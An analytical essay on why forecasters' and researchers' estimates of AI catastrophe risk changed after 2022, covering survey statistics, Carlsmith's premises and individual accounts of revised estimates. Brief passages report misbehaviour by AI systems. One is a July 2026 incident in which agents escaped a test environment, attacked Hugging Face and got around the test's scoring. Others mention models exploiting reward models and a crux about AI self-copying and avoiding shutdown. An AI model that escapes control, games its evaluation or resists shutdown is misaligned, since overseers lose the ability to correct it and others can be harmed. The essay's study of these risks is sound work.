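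| Premise | September 2022 | May 2023 | May divided by September | Logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 67.5% | 80% | 1.19 | +0.17 |
| Incentives | 85% | 90% | 1.06 | +0.06 |
| Alignment difficulty | 50% | 58% | 1.16 | +0.15 |
| High-impact failures | 30% | 25% | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 5% | 0.37 | −0.99 |
| Catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% | 0.52 | −0.65 |
| **Product of the medians** | **0.89%** | **0.21%** | **0.23** | **−1.45** |
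| **Median stated total** | **0.3%** | **1%** | | |

The increases in the first three premises would by themselves have multiplied the product by almost 1.5, but the decreases in the last three divided it by about six. On the logarithmic measure, disempowerment accounts for 69% of the net fall, catastrophe for 45% and high-impact failures for 13%. These shares sum to more than 100% because the three increases offset some of the decreases, by about a quarter of the net fall.

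Multiplying the superforecasters' medians for the first four premises gives the chance that misaligned AI does more than a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, which rose from 8.6% in September 2022 to 10.4% in May 2023. Over the same period, they lowered their estimate of the chance that such a disaster would end in humanity losing control. They had come to think powerful AI was more likely to arrive and harder to align, but that people were much more likely to contain it.

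The fall in the catastrophe premise doesn't belong to any of the three factors, and it may reflect less rethinking than its size suggests. In September, eleven forecasters thought permanent disempowerment was at least 75% likely to be an existential catastrophe, eight gave it 20% or less, and only two were in between. The median was near the edge of that gap, so a few people changing their minds could move it a long way. If two of the eleven had lowered their estimates to 20% or less, the median would have dropped from 76.5% to 50% without anyone else changing theirs.

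### Can the product fall while the total rises?

The superforecasters' median premises imply that the risk fell by three-quarters, while their median totals imply that it at least tripled. The forecasters need not have contradicted themselves, because no single forecaster gave all these medians. As the earlier three-person example showed, medians can multiply to the wrong total even when everyone's arithmetic is right, and the September answers show how large the error can be.

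Twenty of the 21 forecasters gave a probability for all six premises. Multiplying each person's six answers gives a median result of about 0.14%, while multiplying the median answers for each premise gives 0.89%, over six times as high. The results differ because 15 of the 21 forecasters gave 10% or less to at least one premise, but they doubted different ones. One gave 5% to the premise about timelines, another gave 5% to alignment difficulty, and a third gave 0.001% to high-impact failures. Each of those answers brings that person's estimate of the risk close to zero, but no premise had a median below 13.5%.

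Agreement can make this error disappear. Imagine three forecasters judging a chain with two premises, before and after they talk to each other.

| | Before: premises | Before: total | After: premises | After: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 50% and 10% | 5% | 40% and 40% | 16% |
| Forecaster B | 10% and 50% | 5% | 40% and 40% | 16% |
| Forecaster C | 50% and 50% | 25% | 40% and 40% | 16% |
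| **Median** | **50% and 50%** | **5%** | **40% and 40%** | **16%** |

The medians for both premises fall, and their product falls from 25% to 16%. But the median total more than triples, without anyone having made a mistake, because A and B have each given up their one strong doubt.

Something similar could have happened to the superforecasters once they began to work as a team. We can't check, because the public spreadsheet gives only medians for May. But in September most forecasters' stated totals matched the product of their own answers. If that was still true in May, the typical forecaster's own product had risen to about 1%, and the fall in the product of the medians doesn't show how worried the typical forecaster was. In that case, the logarithmic shares above divide up a fall that may have occurred in few forecasters' own estimates. The separate medians are safer to use, because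 more than half of the May group gave disempowerment 5% or less, whatever they gave for the other premises.

The rise in the median total is better supported, although the September figure comes from only 18 people. Three others answered in words ("Less than 1%", "Well below .5%" and "20% or around 0%"). The September median is 0.2% or 0.3% under any reasonable reading of those answers.

In May 2023, the superforecasters also forecast AGI, with median probabilities of 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. If AGI existed by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that losing control of it would cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. Multiplying 40% by 6% gives 2.4%, more than twice their total for Carlsmith's chain, although this is also a product of medians. The later deadline could explain the difference, since it allows 130 more years for such a catastrophe.

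The superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, half the 80% they gave for APS systems by the same year. Carlsmith says the two estimates are technically compatible because the thresholds differ, but he questions whether the definitions justify so large a gap. Comparing this 40% with the 67.5% from September does not show that the superforecasters' timelines had lengthened.

### New members, team discussion or ChatGPT?

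Between the two sets of medians, twelve people joined, the forecasters talked to each other, and AI advanced with the release of ChatGPT and then GPT-4.

The new members alone could have produced some of the changes. Suppose that none of the original 21 changed an answer and that all 33 people count towards the May median. If eight of the new members gave disempowerment less than 5% and the other four gave it more, the median would fall from 13.5% to 5%. Likewise, if eight new members answered above 80% on timelines and four answered below, that median would rise from 67.5% to 80%.

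It is much harder to attribute all the changes to the newcomers alone. If no original member had changed an answer, at least ten of the 12 newcomers would have had to state a total of 1% or more and at least eight would have had to put disempowerment at 5% or less, so at least six would have had to do both. With disempowerment at 5%, a forecaster's answers to the other five premises must multiply to at least 20% to give a total of 1%, and only one of the original group had given answers that high. Some of the original members must therefore have changed their answers, unless the newcomers thought very differently from them or stated totals that didn't follow from their premises.

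Team discussion could have changed those answers in either direction, by exposing weak arguments for disempowerment or by persuading someone with a very low estimate that they were overconfident. It could also have corrected two forecasters who seem to have given overall probabilities where the survey asked for conditional ones. That correction would have raised their answers for the later premises, so it can't explain why those medians fell.

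The increases for timelines and incentives are what one would expect from people who had watched ChatGPT become popular and GPT-4 improve on it. It is less clear how these chatbots should have changed estimates of alignment difficulty, since people cited them as evidence both that alignment is hard and that it is easy. Forecasters could have lowered their estimates of disempowerment by reasoning that governments were now paying attention to AI well before it was dangerous, though a more capable chatbot isn't an obvious reason to lower them.

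To isolate the effect of ChatGPT, we would need a median from the same people who forecast in May, taken after the team discussion but before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Good Judgment's spreadsheet has no median between the September forecasts, which people made alone, and the May forecasts of the larger group. We therefore can't tell how much of any change came from ChatGPT, the team discussion or the different group of forecasters.

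The forecasters' published reviews don't separate them either. Seventeen of the 21 let Good Judgment publish their reviews, but these date from September 2022, so they explain the original answers, not the later revisions. One reader of Carlsmith's post on the results wanted to know how the superforecasters had justified such low numbers for high-impact failures and disempowerment in writing. Knowing what forecasters wrote when they lowered their earlier, higher numbers would be just as useful for explaining the change.

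### Why Carlsmith updated only somewhat

Carlsmith compared the May medians with his own numbers from 2021. The superforecasters were more worried than he had been on the first three premises. Their medians multiply to a 42% chance that by 2070 people will have both the ability and strong incentives to build APS systems, and that aligning them will be hard. His numbers multiply to 21%. But the superforecasters gave lower answers on the last three premises, which made their product for all six lower than his. The largest difference was on disempowerment, which he put at 40% and they put at 5%.

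He said that he had moved somewhat, but not heavily, towards their total. The written arguments in the reviews hadn't affected him much, and without persuasive arguments he was unsure how far to defer to the numbers. Superforecasters have earned their reputation mostly on short-range questions, and forecasting for 2070 is a different kind of task. But he acknowledged a reason to take the numbers more seriously than the reviews. Much of the disagreement may be about how much weight to give considerations that both sides already know, and a good forecaster may be better at weighing them than at explaining how.

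Carlsmith was especially reluctant to defer to the superforecasters on the catastrophe premise, which he regards as largely a question of ethics. This disagreement makes little difference to the comparison, because their medians would still have multiplied to only 0.5% if they had given that premise his 95% instead of 40%.

He also already knew that he was more worried than many thoughtful people who had looked at the subject, and had allowed for this in his estimate, so the superforecasters' lower total was roughly what he would have expected. He accepted that it should still make him less worried, because a higher total would have made him more worried. But the change could be small. Suppose he began at 10%, thought there was an 80% chance that their total would be lower than his, and would have gone up to 14% if it had been higher. His starting estimate should equal the probability-weighted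 average of the estimates he might end up with, so a lower total should take him to 9%, since 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 14% = 10%.

He also mentioned that neither financial markets nor academic economists seemed to think explosive economic growth from AI was as likely as he did. Together with the superforecasters' forecasts, this had made him "somewhat more skeptical of my inside-view take", meaning the estimate he reaches from his own understanding of the problem before adjusting for what others believe. He didn't publish a new total or say which premises he had assigned lower probabilities.

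Part of Carlsmith's evidence came from a larger project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months in 2022 forecasting a range of catastrophes. Carlsmith took the tournament and Good Judgment's project together to show that superforecasters generally reach lower estimates than his even after engaging with the arguments in some depth. A tournament participant disagreed in a reply to his post, saying that most of the superforecasters there hadn't engaged in any depth and that they barely argued, at least in that person's subgroup. This objection applies less to Good Judgment's original 21 forecasters, who had to judge Carlsmith's argument premise by premise.

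## Did survey respondents' risk estimates rise when their timelines shortened?

In the largest surveys of AI researchers, changes in risk estimates have been only loosely related to changes in timelines. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers moved their forecast for machines that outperform people at every task 13 years earlier, but their median estimate of the risk of human extinction or something similarly bad stayed at 5%. By December 2024, they had moved the forecast only another five years earlier, and their median risk estimate had doubled to 10%. Superforecasters seem to expect AGI much sooner than they did in 2022, but there is little sign that they are much more worried about it.

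### The AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* by Katja Grace, who led all four surveys, the group emails people who have recently published at leading venues and keeps most of its questions the same from survey to survey. One question asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means that machines working without human help can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

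| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When researchers answered | June–August | October | December |
| Answers analysed | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| Year by which HLMI is 50% likely | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Median risk of extinction or similar | 5% | 5% | 10% |

For AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the group invited authors from two large conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. It widened the net to six conferences and journals for AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) and used the same six in 2024. The results of the 2024 survey came out only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that 19,874 invitations brought 2,052 replies, some of which AI Impacts discarded because it had invited those people by mistake. (Portfolio also gives 2059 instead of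 2060 for the 2022 forecast.)

The risk figures in the table are answers to a general question about the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The question has no deadline, so a researcher whose timelines shortened had little reason to raise her answer unless she thought an early arrival was more dangerous than a late one. In 2023 some respondents got a version limited to the next 100 years, and their median was also 5%. Moving HLMI from 2060 to 2047 should hardly affect answers to that version either, because its deadline is so distant.

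The doubling of the median in 2024 overstates how much respondents' estimates rose. People tend to answer these questions with round numbers like 1%, 5% or 10%, so the median can jump from one to the next when only a few people change their answers. Across all wordings of the 2024 question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, according to Portfolio. If two in every hundred respondents had said 5% instead of 10% or more, the median would have been below 10%. In 2023 the share giving at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the question, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The mean answer to the general question, which doesn't jump in this way, rose by about an eighth, from 16.2% to 18.3%.

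Wording alone can move the median as far as it moved between 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts also asked some respondents about extinction or similar disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI. This is only one way AI advances could cause such a disaster, so it should be no more likely than the disaster in general. But in 2023 the median answer was 10%, twice the median for the general question. Tversky and Koehler's students made the same kind of mistake when they gave a higher probability in response to a more detailed description.

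The loss-of-control question gives a second test of whether risk estimates followed timelines, and the answers show no sign of a rise between 2022 and 2023, when the forecast HLMI date moved most. The median was 10% in both years, and the mean fell slightly, from 20.5% to 19.4%. Only 162 people answered the question in 2022, so the fall may be noise.

A change in who replies could also produce a rise. If 30% of respondents put the risk at 40% and the other 70% put it at 6%, the mean is 16.2%, as in 2023. If the worried group grows to 36%, perhaps because busy colleagues with no strong opinion have stopped answering surveys, the mean rises to 18.2% without anyone changing their mind. AI Impacts found in 2023 that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, but it couldn't compare the opinions of people who replied with those of people who didn't. According to the 2024 survey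 paper, the survey also probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues.

An extreme case shows how much the sample can matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% to nearly the same question among people surveyed just before a Harvard event on the subject.

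The timelines depend on wording too. When AI Impacts asked when all occupations would become fully automatable, instead of when machines could do every task, the 50% date was 2164 in 2022, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. Both forecasts moved earlier from 2022 to 2023 and again from 2023 to 2024, so the direction is fairly secure. But the time researchers thought they had left to solve safety problems in 2024 could be put at either 18 or 74 years, depending on which question is used.

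### What an unchanged median can hide

A median is the middle answer, and it can stay put while everyone changes their mind. Here are five invented researchers before and after ChatGPT:

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 1% | 5% |
| Researcher B | 2% | 1% |
| Researcher C | 5% | 20% |
| Researcher D | 10% | 2% |
| Researcher E | 30% | 35% |
| **Median** | **5%** | **5%** |
| **Mean** | **9.6%** | **12.6%** |

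Researcher C's risk estimate has quadrupled and researcher D's has fallen to a fifth of what it was, but the median hasn't changed. The median survey response could likewise have stayed at 5% in 2022 and 2023 even if individual estimates shifted. Changes in separate factors could also have cancelled out within one person's estimate.

When researchers survey the same people over time, some raise their forecasts and others lower them. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a three-year survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), described in its *Introducing LEAP*. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked panelists how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are at level 7 and the rise of humans is at level 10. Between the two surveys, the experts' average rose by 0.20 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39. The institute's *Experts and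 Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, of the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both surveys, 15% raised their answer by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by that much. The scale measures impact, which may be good or bad, so the results don't show how panelists' p(doom) changed.

AI Impacts mostly surveys different people each time, which can further hide how individuals' views changed. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives an example from before ChatGPT. In 2019, researchers surveyed a new sample and also went back to some of the people who had answered in 2016. The date for a 50% chance of human-level AI moved only from 2058 to 2060 between the two separate samples, but from 2062 to 2076 among the people who answered twice. The returning group was small, with only 22 people answering one set of questions about dates. AI Impacts warns that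 the 2019 survey also defined human-level AI differently, but a change that affected both groups wouldn't easily explain why the date moved so much further in one of them.

The published averages also don't show which dates and risk estimates came from the same person. AI Impacts fits a curve to each researcher's answers about dates, averages the curves and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%. No individual researcher may therefore have forecast 2047, and the one who gave the median risk may have expected HLMI in 2030 or 2100. Comparing each person's old and new dates with their old and new risk estimates would help show whether shorter timelines made people more worried.

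Many respondents may not have used their timelines to answer the risk question. Only 21% of the experts Field surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, an argument for expecting AI to seek power. Someone unfamiliar with it might answer 5% just to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", and could give the same answer after moving their HLMI forecast ten years earlier.

### Superforecasters before and after ChatGPT

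The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, provides a baseline from just before ChatGPT's release. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, an outcome less severe than extinction. The institute asked about a catastrophe of the same size in a LEAP survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

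| Median chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 (unconfirmed) | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If the unconfirmed row is right, the superforecasters' estimate for 2030 rose tenfold but is still only one in a thousand, and their estimate for 2100 rose by about an eighth. These changes would fit people who think dangerous AI could come sooner but would be hardly more dangerous when it does. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives catastrophe medians only for experts, and only assuming slow or rapid progress. If the reported superforecaster figures also assume slow progress, the superforecasters'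 overall estimate could be much higher.

The superforecasters did have a reason to shorten their timelines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 tournament questions that could be settled by mid-2025. One was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

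The change in the superforecasters' AGI dates is harder to measure. In spring 2026 the median superforecaster on LEAP gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2047 if that happens. The experts also gave 80%, with a median date of 2050. Multiplying the superforecasters' 80% by the 50% conditional chance of arrival by 2047 gives about a 40% chance of AGI by that year. In May 2023 Good Judgment's superforecasters gave a 40% chance by 2070, so on this comparison the date for a 40% chance moved 23 years earlier.

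A comparison with the 2022 tournament suggests an even larger change. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* puts the tournament superforecasters' median predictions into Cotra's model of when enough computing power will be available for transformative AI, and gets a median of about 2090. But the superforecasters never gave that date themselves, and the definitions and the people differ in all three cases. Timelines probably shortened, but nobody can say precisely by how much.

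More surprisingly, the later experts gave lower estimates. In 2022 the median expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. In 2026 the median was 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress. The most likely explanation is that the institute asked different experts. Of the tournament's experts, 42% had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. LEAP draws on a broader group that includes economists and people from industry. The lower medians therefore don't show that experts became less worried as AI improved.

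### How much should faster progress raise the risk?

The slow and rapid scenarios come closer to a direct test of whether timelines affect risk, because the same people considered both. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one, and the estimate for 2030 is more than 12 times as high.

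So these experts think fast progress is dangerous, but an ordinary change in timelines would have only a modest effect on their totals. Suppose an expert agrees with the medians for 2100 and, ignoring anything between the two scenarios, gives rapid progress a 20% chance. Her total is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. If a new model leads her to double the chance of rapid progress to 40%, her total rises to 5.2%. Although that is a large revision to her timelines, she will answer 5% both times if she rounds to the nearest 5%.

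Both optimists and pessimists on the panel said fast progress adds danger because it leaves society and lawmakers less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Yet the median expert gave only a 5% chance of a catastrophe by the same date, even if progress was rapid. Much more has to go wrong to kill 800 million people than to kill 50, and some of the gap reflects confidence that people would intervene. Good Judgment's superforecasters were optimistic about a similar step in Carlsmith's argument.

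### The adversarial collaboration

To bring participants' estimates closer together, the 2022 tournament put them in teams and offered prizes for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers hoped participants would reach shared estimates by combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction, but for most risks the participants didn't agree.

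The institute then ran a smaller, more intensive exercise, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Among the 22 participants, the concerned group, all domain experts, gave a median 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave a median of 0.12%. The participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions with answers by 2030 that would do most to change their minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

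Neither group moved much towards the other. They expected the answer to one of the strongest near-term questions to close only about 5% of the gap between them, or about one percentage point out of 20.

Answering a seemingly important question may barely narrow the gap between two people's risk estimates. Say a concerned person's estimate is 20% and she thinks such a finding is 80% likely. Her estimate will fall to 17.5% if it doesn't happen, but rise only to about 20.6% if it does, because she already allowed for it. If the sceptic stays close to 0.1% either way and we give the finding a 50% chance, the gap shrinks by about one point on average. It would shrink more if the sceptic were ready to go up to 5%, but he would need to see the finding as strong evidence of a catastrophe, and he may think that a system capable of copying itself would still be easy to contain.

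This makes it hard to trace a person's total estimate to events that everyone can observe. Two people can agree about what AI will be able to do in 2030 and still differ more than a hundredfold about the danger. If one of them doubles her estimate after a new model comes out, the model's test scores alone won't explain the change, because someone else could accept the same scores and not change his estimate. We would also need to know what she thinks the scores imply about alignment and about how people will respond.

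The 5% figure comes from only 22 people and depends on their predictions of how they would react to events that hadn't happened yet. Those predictions might be wrong. The figure also covers only questions they thought of in advance, and a surprise might change their minds more.

The two groups' estimates were much closer for the distant future. Asked about the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median chance of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity, such as a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction. That question covered more outcomes than the one about 2100, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. But the closer estimates suggest that the groups disagree partly about how soon things could go badly wrong. A sceptic who came to expect the same trouble within decades might therefore end up much closer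 to the concerned group.

A surprise in July 2026 might test this. OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report from SMARTmania, says that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test was scored and get around the scoring. A concerned forecaster could see this as evidence that AI systems will evade human control, while a sceptic could point out that people noticed and stopped them. The Forecasting Research Institute had closed its catastrophe survey on 10 June, so its 2026 figures don't show how its panelists interpreted the attack.

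## Which factor do researchers name when they explain their own revisions?

Surveys rarely ask people why their estimates changed, but some researchers and forum writers have explained their own revisions. Of nine such accounts from 2022 onwards, five describe a fall in p(doom), two a rise, one no clear change and one only a change in timelines. The writers whose estimates fell mostly credit language models that seem easier to align than they had feared, or governments that took AI more seriously than they had expected. No writer attributes a higher estimate to shorter timelines alone. The count is weak evidence about researchers in general, because nearly all of these people belong to the same small community, and many who changed their minds never explained why.

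### Shorter timelines

The most detailed account of a change in timelines is Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, published in August 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT. It compares her forecast for transformative AI at that time with the one she made in 2020.

| Chance that transformative AI exists | 2020 forecast | 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | by about 2032 | by about 2026 |
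| 50% | by about 2050 | by about 2040 |
| 60% | by about 2064 | by about 2050 |

Ajeya Cotra's probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. Stein-Perlman (2022) reported her new median in the title *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. A reader asked him to add that she gave a 15% probability by 2030, so that no one would conclude they were safe until 2040.

Cotra lists her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the first is a change in what she thought transformative AI would need to do, rather than a discovery about AI systems. She had assumed it would need to do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough for AI to automate most of the work of developing AI, since the better AI that resulted could soon automate the rest. If human developers would need ten years to get from that point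 to an AI scientist, AI developers working ten times as fast would need one.

She also no longer thought the first transformative systems would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, a requirement that would have made them more expensive to train. Further down the list, she corrected an estimate of how much computing a dollar bought in 2020, which had been too low by a factor of nearly ten, and near the end she cited surprisingly fast progress on some benchmarks. At least part of the ten-year change comes from her less demanding definition of a transformative system, so someone who kept the old definition would have revised their estimate less.

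Cotra doesn't give a new p(doom) with her new dates. If she thought transformative AI was equally dangerous whenever it arrived, her probability of a catastrophe from AI arriving by 2036 would have risen by a factor of 2.3, and her probability of one from AI arriving by 2050 by a factor of only 1.2. But she was also considering a reason for hope, which was that researchers might use limited AI systems to make very fast progress on alignment in the last few months or year before anyone built a system able to take over the world.

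Around the end of 2023, a contributor to a forum discussion instead attributed shorter timelines to steady progress, because each year of it left less time for an unexpected slowdown before AGI. The contributor thought ChatGPT and GPT-4 hadn't much surprised people who followed the field closely. The contributor's p(doom) still fell, because the public debate about AI risk had opened up so much. Another forum commenter suspected that some people's timelines had shortened because they hadn't paid much attention to AI until the impressive public results of 2022.

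### Language models and alignment difficulty

A writer who goes by porby changed their mind about alignment while keeping almost the same timelines. In 2022 the Future Fund's prize prompted porby to write *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*, which treats the risk as lower the later AGI arrives. People would probably be fine if AGI took 100 years, but not if existing designs somehow scaled up to AGI the next day. Porby found the Future Fund's own 15% estimate reasonable for timelines mostly beyond 2050. With a median of 2030, the outlook was much worse, and "P(doom) becomes a question of timelines".

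Just over a year later, porby reported having lowered their p(doom) to about 30%. Most of the remaining risk came from misuse in a broad sense, as more organisations got access to destabilizing AI. Porby's estimate of the chance that a technical safety failure would cause an existential catastrophe had dropped by 75–90%, to around 5%, which implies an earlier estimate of 20–50%. If the other 25 points were the same in 2022, the total fell from between 45% and 75% to about 30%. The large improvement in one factor therefore reduced the total by a smaller proportion, as it would in Christiano's outcome tree.

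Finding a mistake in an old argument led porby to lower the estimate. Without noticing, porby had assumed that dangerous AI would come from an unlimited search through all possible programs, which would exploit any tiny error in its instructions. Real training is more constrained. A language model gets detailed feedback on every word it predicts, and porby now thought this left little room for it to develop goals about the outside world.

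Porby already knew the facts behind this argument in 2022. In that year's post, porby discussed a model that predicts text extremely well without being an agent, and warned that people could turn one into a dangerous agent by running it inside a larger program. By late 2023, porby was reassured about alignment because such a model need not be an agent, but still worried that people could misuse it.

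*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a forum post from 2026, also attributes a fall in its author's p(doom) over about five years mainly to the properties of language models and progress in aligning them. The post starts from a diagram by Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic, which shows how hard alignment could be, from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP (an unsolved problem in mathematics), to impossible.

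To choose between these, the author compares how many person-years of work each problem took. Making steam engines safe took about 15,000 to 30,000, and developing rockets up to the end of Apollo took about 3.5 million. Researchers have put roughly 10,000 into AI safety so far, and the author guesses that alignment is 10–20% done. If progress is proportional to effort, solving alignment would take 50,000 to 100,000 person-years in total, which is more than steam-engine safety took but only a few per cent of what rockets took.

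These figures are shaky. The author got most of them by asking AI models, whose estimates for AI safety ranged from about 3,600 to 27,000 person-years. More importantly, the guess that alignment is 10–20% done assumes that today's work will still be useful for superintelligence. The author explains that people who compare alignment to P versus NP tend to think this work won't be useful, and that the solution depends on some abstract advance that hardly anyone is working on, so they could accept every result of the past five years without becoming any less worried.

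The forum contributor whose timelines had shortened also became more optimistic about alignment, at least for ordinary situations. ChatGPT had shown how well developers could shape a model's behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. The contributor still worried about an AI that works well in its current setting but doesn't let people correct it when circumstances change.

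A reply in the same discussion withdrew some of this optimism, quoting Sherjil Ozair, who had worked on this kind of training for Google's Gemini models. He found that larger models were better at exploiting the reward model, the program that stands in for the human judges, so developers had to keep collecting new judgements and retraining the reward model. ChatGPT's good behaviour may therefore have taken much more work than users could see, and the work may grow as models become more capable.

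Test results have made some people more worried overall. One forum commenter cited them as part of the reason for no longer having a p(doom) below 1–5%. The same commenter thought that experiments gave little support to other premises behind the most confident predictions of doom, and borrowed a distinction from Christiano, who agrees with Yudkowsky that people must get alignment right on the first critical attempt but thinks they can learn a lot from experiments and smaller failures beforehand. But nothing forces developers to learn those lessons before they go ahead, which Christiano thinks makes the institutional problem vastly harder and the scientific problem only slightly harder. Someone persuaded by him should therefore become more worried about society's response than about alignment.

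### Governments that took notice

Another contributor to the same discussion had lowered their p(doom) from around 30% to around 25%, mainly because GPT-4 had led governments to take AI seriously in a way the contributor hadn't predicted. Their timelines hadn't changed, since the only ability of GPT-4 that really surprised them was that it could work with more than text. If society's response was the only factor behind the change, their estimate of the chance that it would fail fell by a sixth, for example from 60% to 50%.

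This contributor was about to join the UK government's AI Safety Institute. The job gave them a reason to think well of government efforts, although they might equally have taken it because they already thought well of those efforts. They expected much of the benefit of government work to come from building expertise in AI policy and testing before anyone needed it.

A government's reaction can lower an estimate by reducing the risk itself or by showing that the risk was never as high as it looked. Toby Ord's discussion of climate change in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, illustrates both. Ord notes that people have reduced the risk by emitting less carbon than they otherwise would have. Scientists have also found that extreme warming in response to a given amount of carbon is less likely than they feared. A new safety institute reduces AI risk in the first way, if it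 works. The discovery that politicians can be roused to act lowers the estimate in the second way, even if the institute achieves nothing.

The distinction affects how a person should revise their estimate when a measure fails. Someone who lowered their p(doom) because of the 2023 US executive order had reason to raise it again when President Trump rescinded the order. Someone who lowered it because governments had proved quicker to act than expected could keep part of the reduction, though the reversal also showed how quickly governments can change course.

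Ord dates the change in governments' attitude to October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. ChatGPT was released a month later. By the end of 2023, 28 countries and the European Union had signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, and the US and UK had each launched a safety institute. Someone who attributes a revision entirely to society's response may therefore be reacting partly to events that ChatGPT didn't cause.

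In 2025 another forum writer said their estimate had fallen from about 5% to about 1% over a couple of years. Of the 11 considerations the writer listed, five reduced the risk, three increased it and three had an unclear effect. Most of those that reduced it concerned society's response. The writer thought that the public had come to dislike AI, and that revenue was spreading across many companies, which made it less likely that any single company would outgrow its government. The writer also thought timelines were getting longer, which left more time for regulation.

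The list doesn't explain why the estimate fell as far as it did, from 5% to 1%. If the five reassuring considerations were equally important and nothing counted against them, each would have to cut the risk by about 28% to produce that fall. A commenter raised the same objection. The writer had described both figures as a matter of vibes and had written the post in about half an hour.

### When the factors pull in opposite directions

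Most of these people changed their minds about more than one thing. The table shows which changes made them more or less worried.

| Account | Stated p(doom) | Timelines | Alignment difficulty | Response | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| porby, 2023 | fell to 30% | no change | less worried | not given | now the main risk |
| Contributor joining the UK institute | 30% to 25% | no change | less worried for the next five years | less worried | more worried for the next five years |
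| Contributor with shorter timelines | fell, no figure | more worried | less worried in ordinary use | less worried | more worried |
| Ord, 2024 | no clear direction from 10% | not given | mixed | governments better, racing worse | mixed with other pandemic risks |

The contributor with shorter timelines credited the public debate with lowering their p(doom). They called the effect moderate rather than massive because their shorter timelines had offset some of it.

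Ord's changes came closest to cancelling each other out. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within 100 years at 1 in 10. At that time the leading systems were game-playing agents such as AlphaGo, which learned to win by any means and had no information about human values. The language models that replaced them aren't agents by default, and were trained on about a trillion words of human writing, including a great deal about right and wrong. Ord said the problem had shifted from giving an AI enough information about ethics to making it care.

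But language models also need enormous amounts of computing power, which made once cautious laboratories dependent on large companies that wanted products quickly. The race between a few laboratories became one between some of the world's largest companies. Ord thought language models had mixed effects, the racing was bad and the better governance was good. He did not see the overall risk clearly rising or falling.

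His answer is also too coarse to show a moderate change. He said he usually rounds such estimates to the nearest factor of ten, so he would still report 1 in 10 if his estimate doubled to 1 in 5 or halved to 1 in 20.

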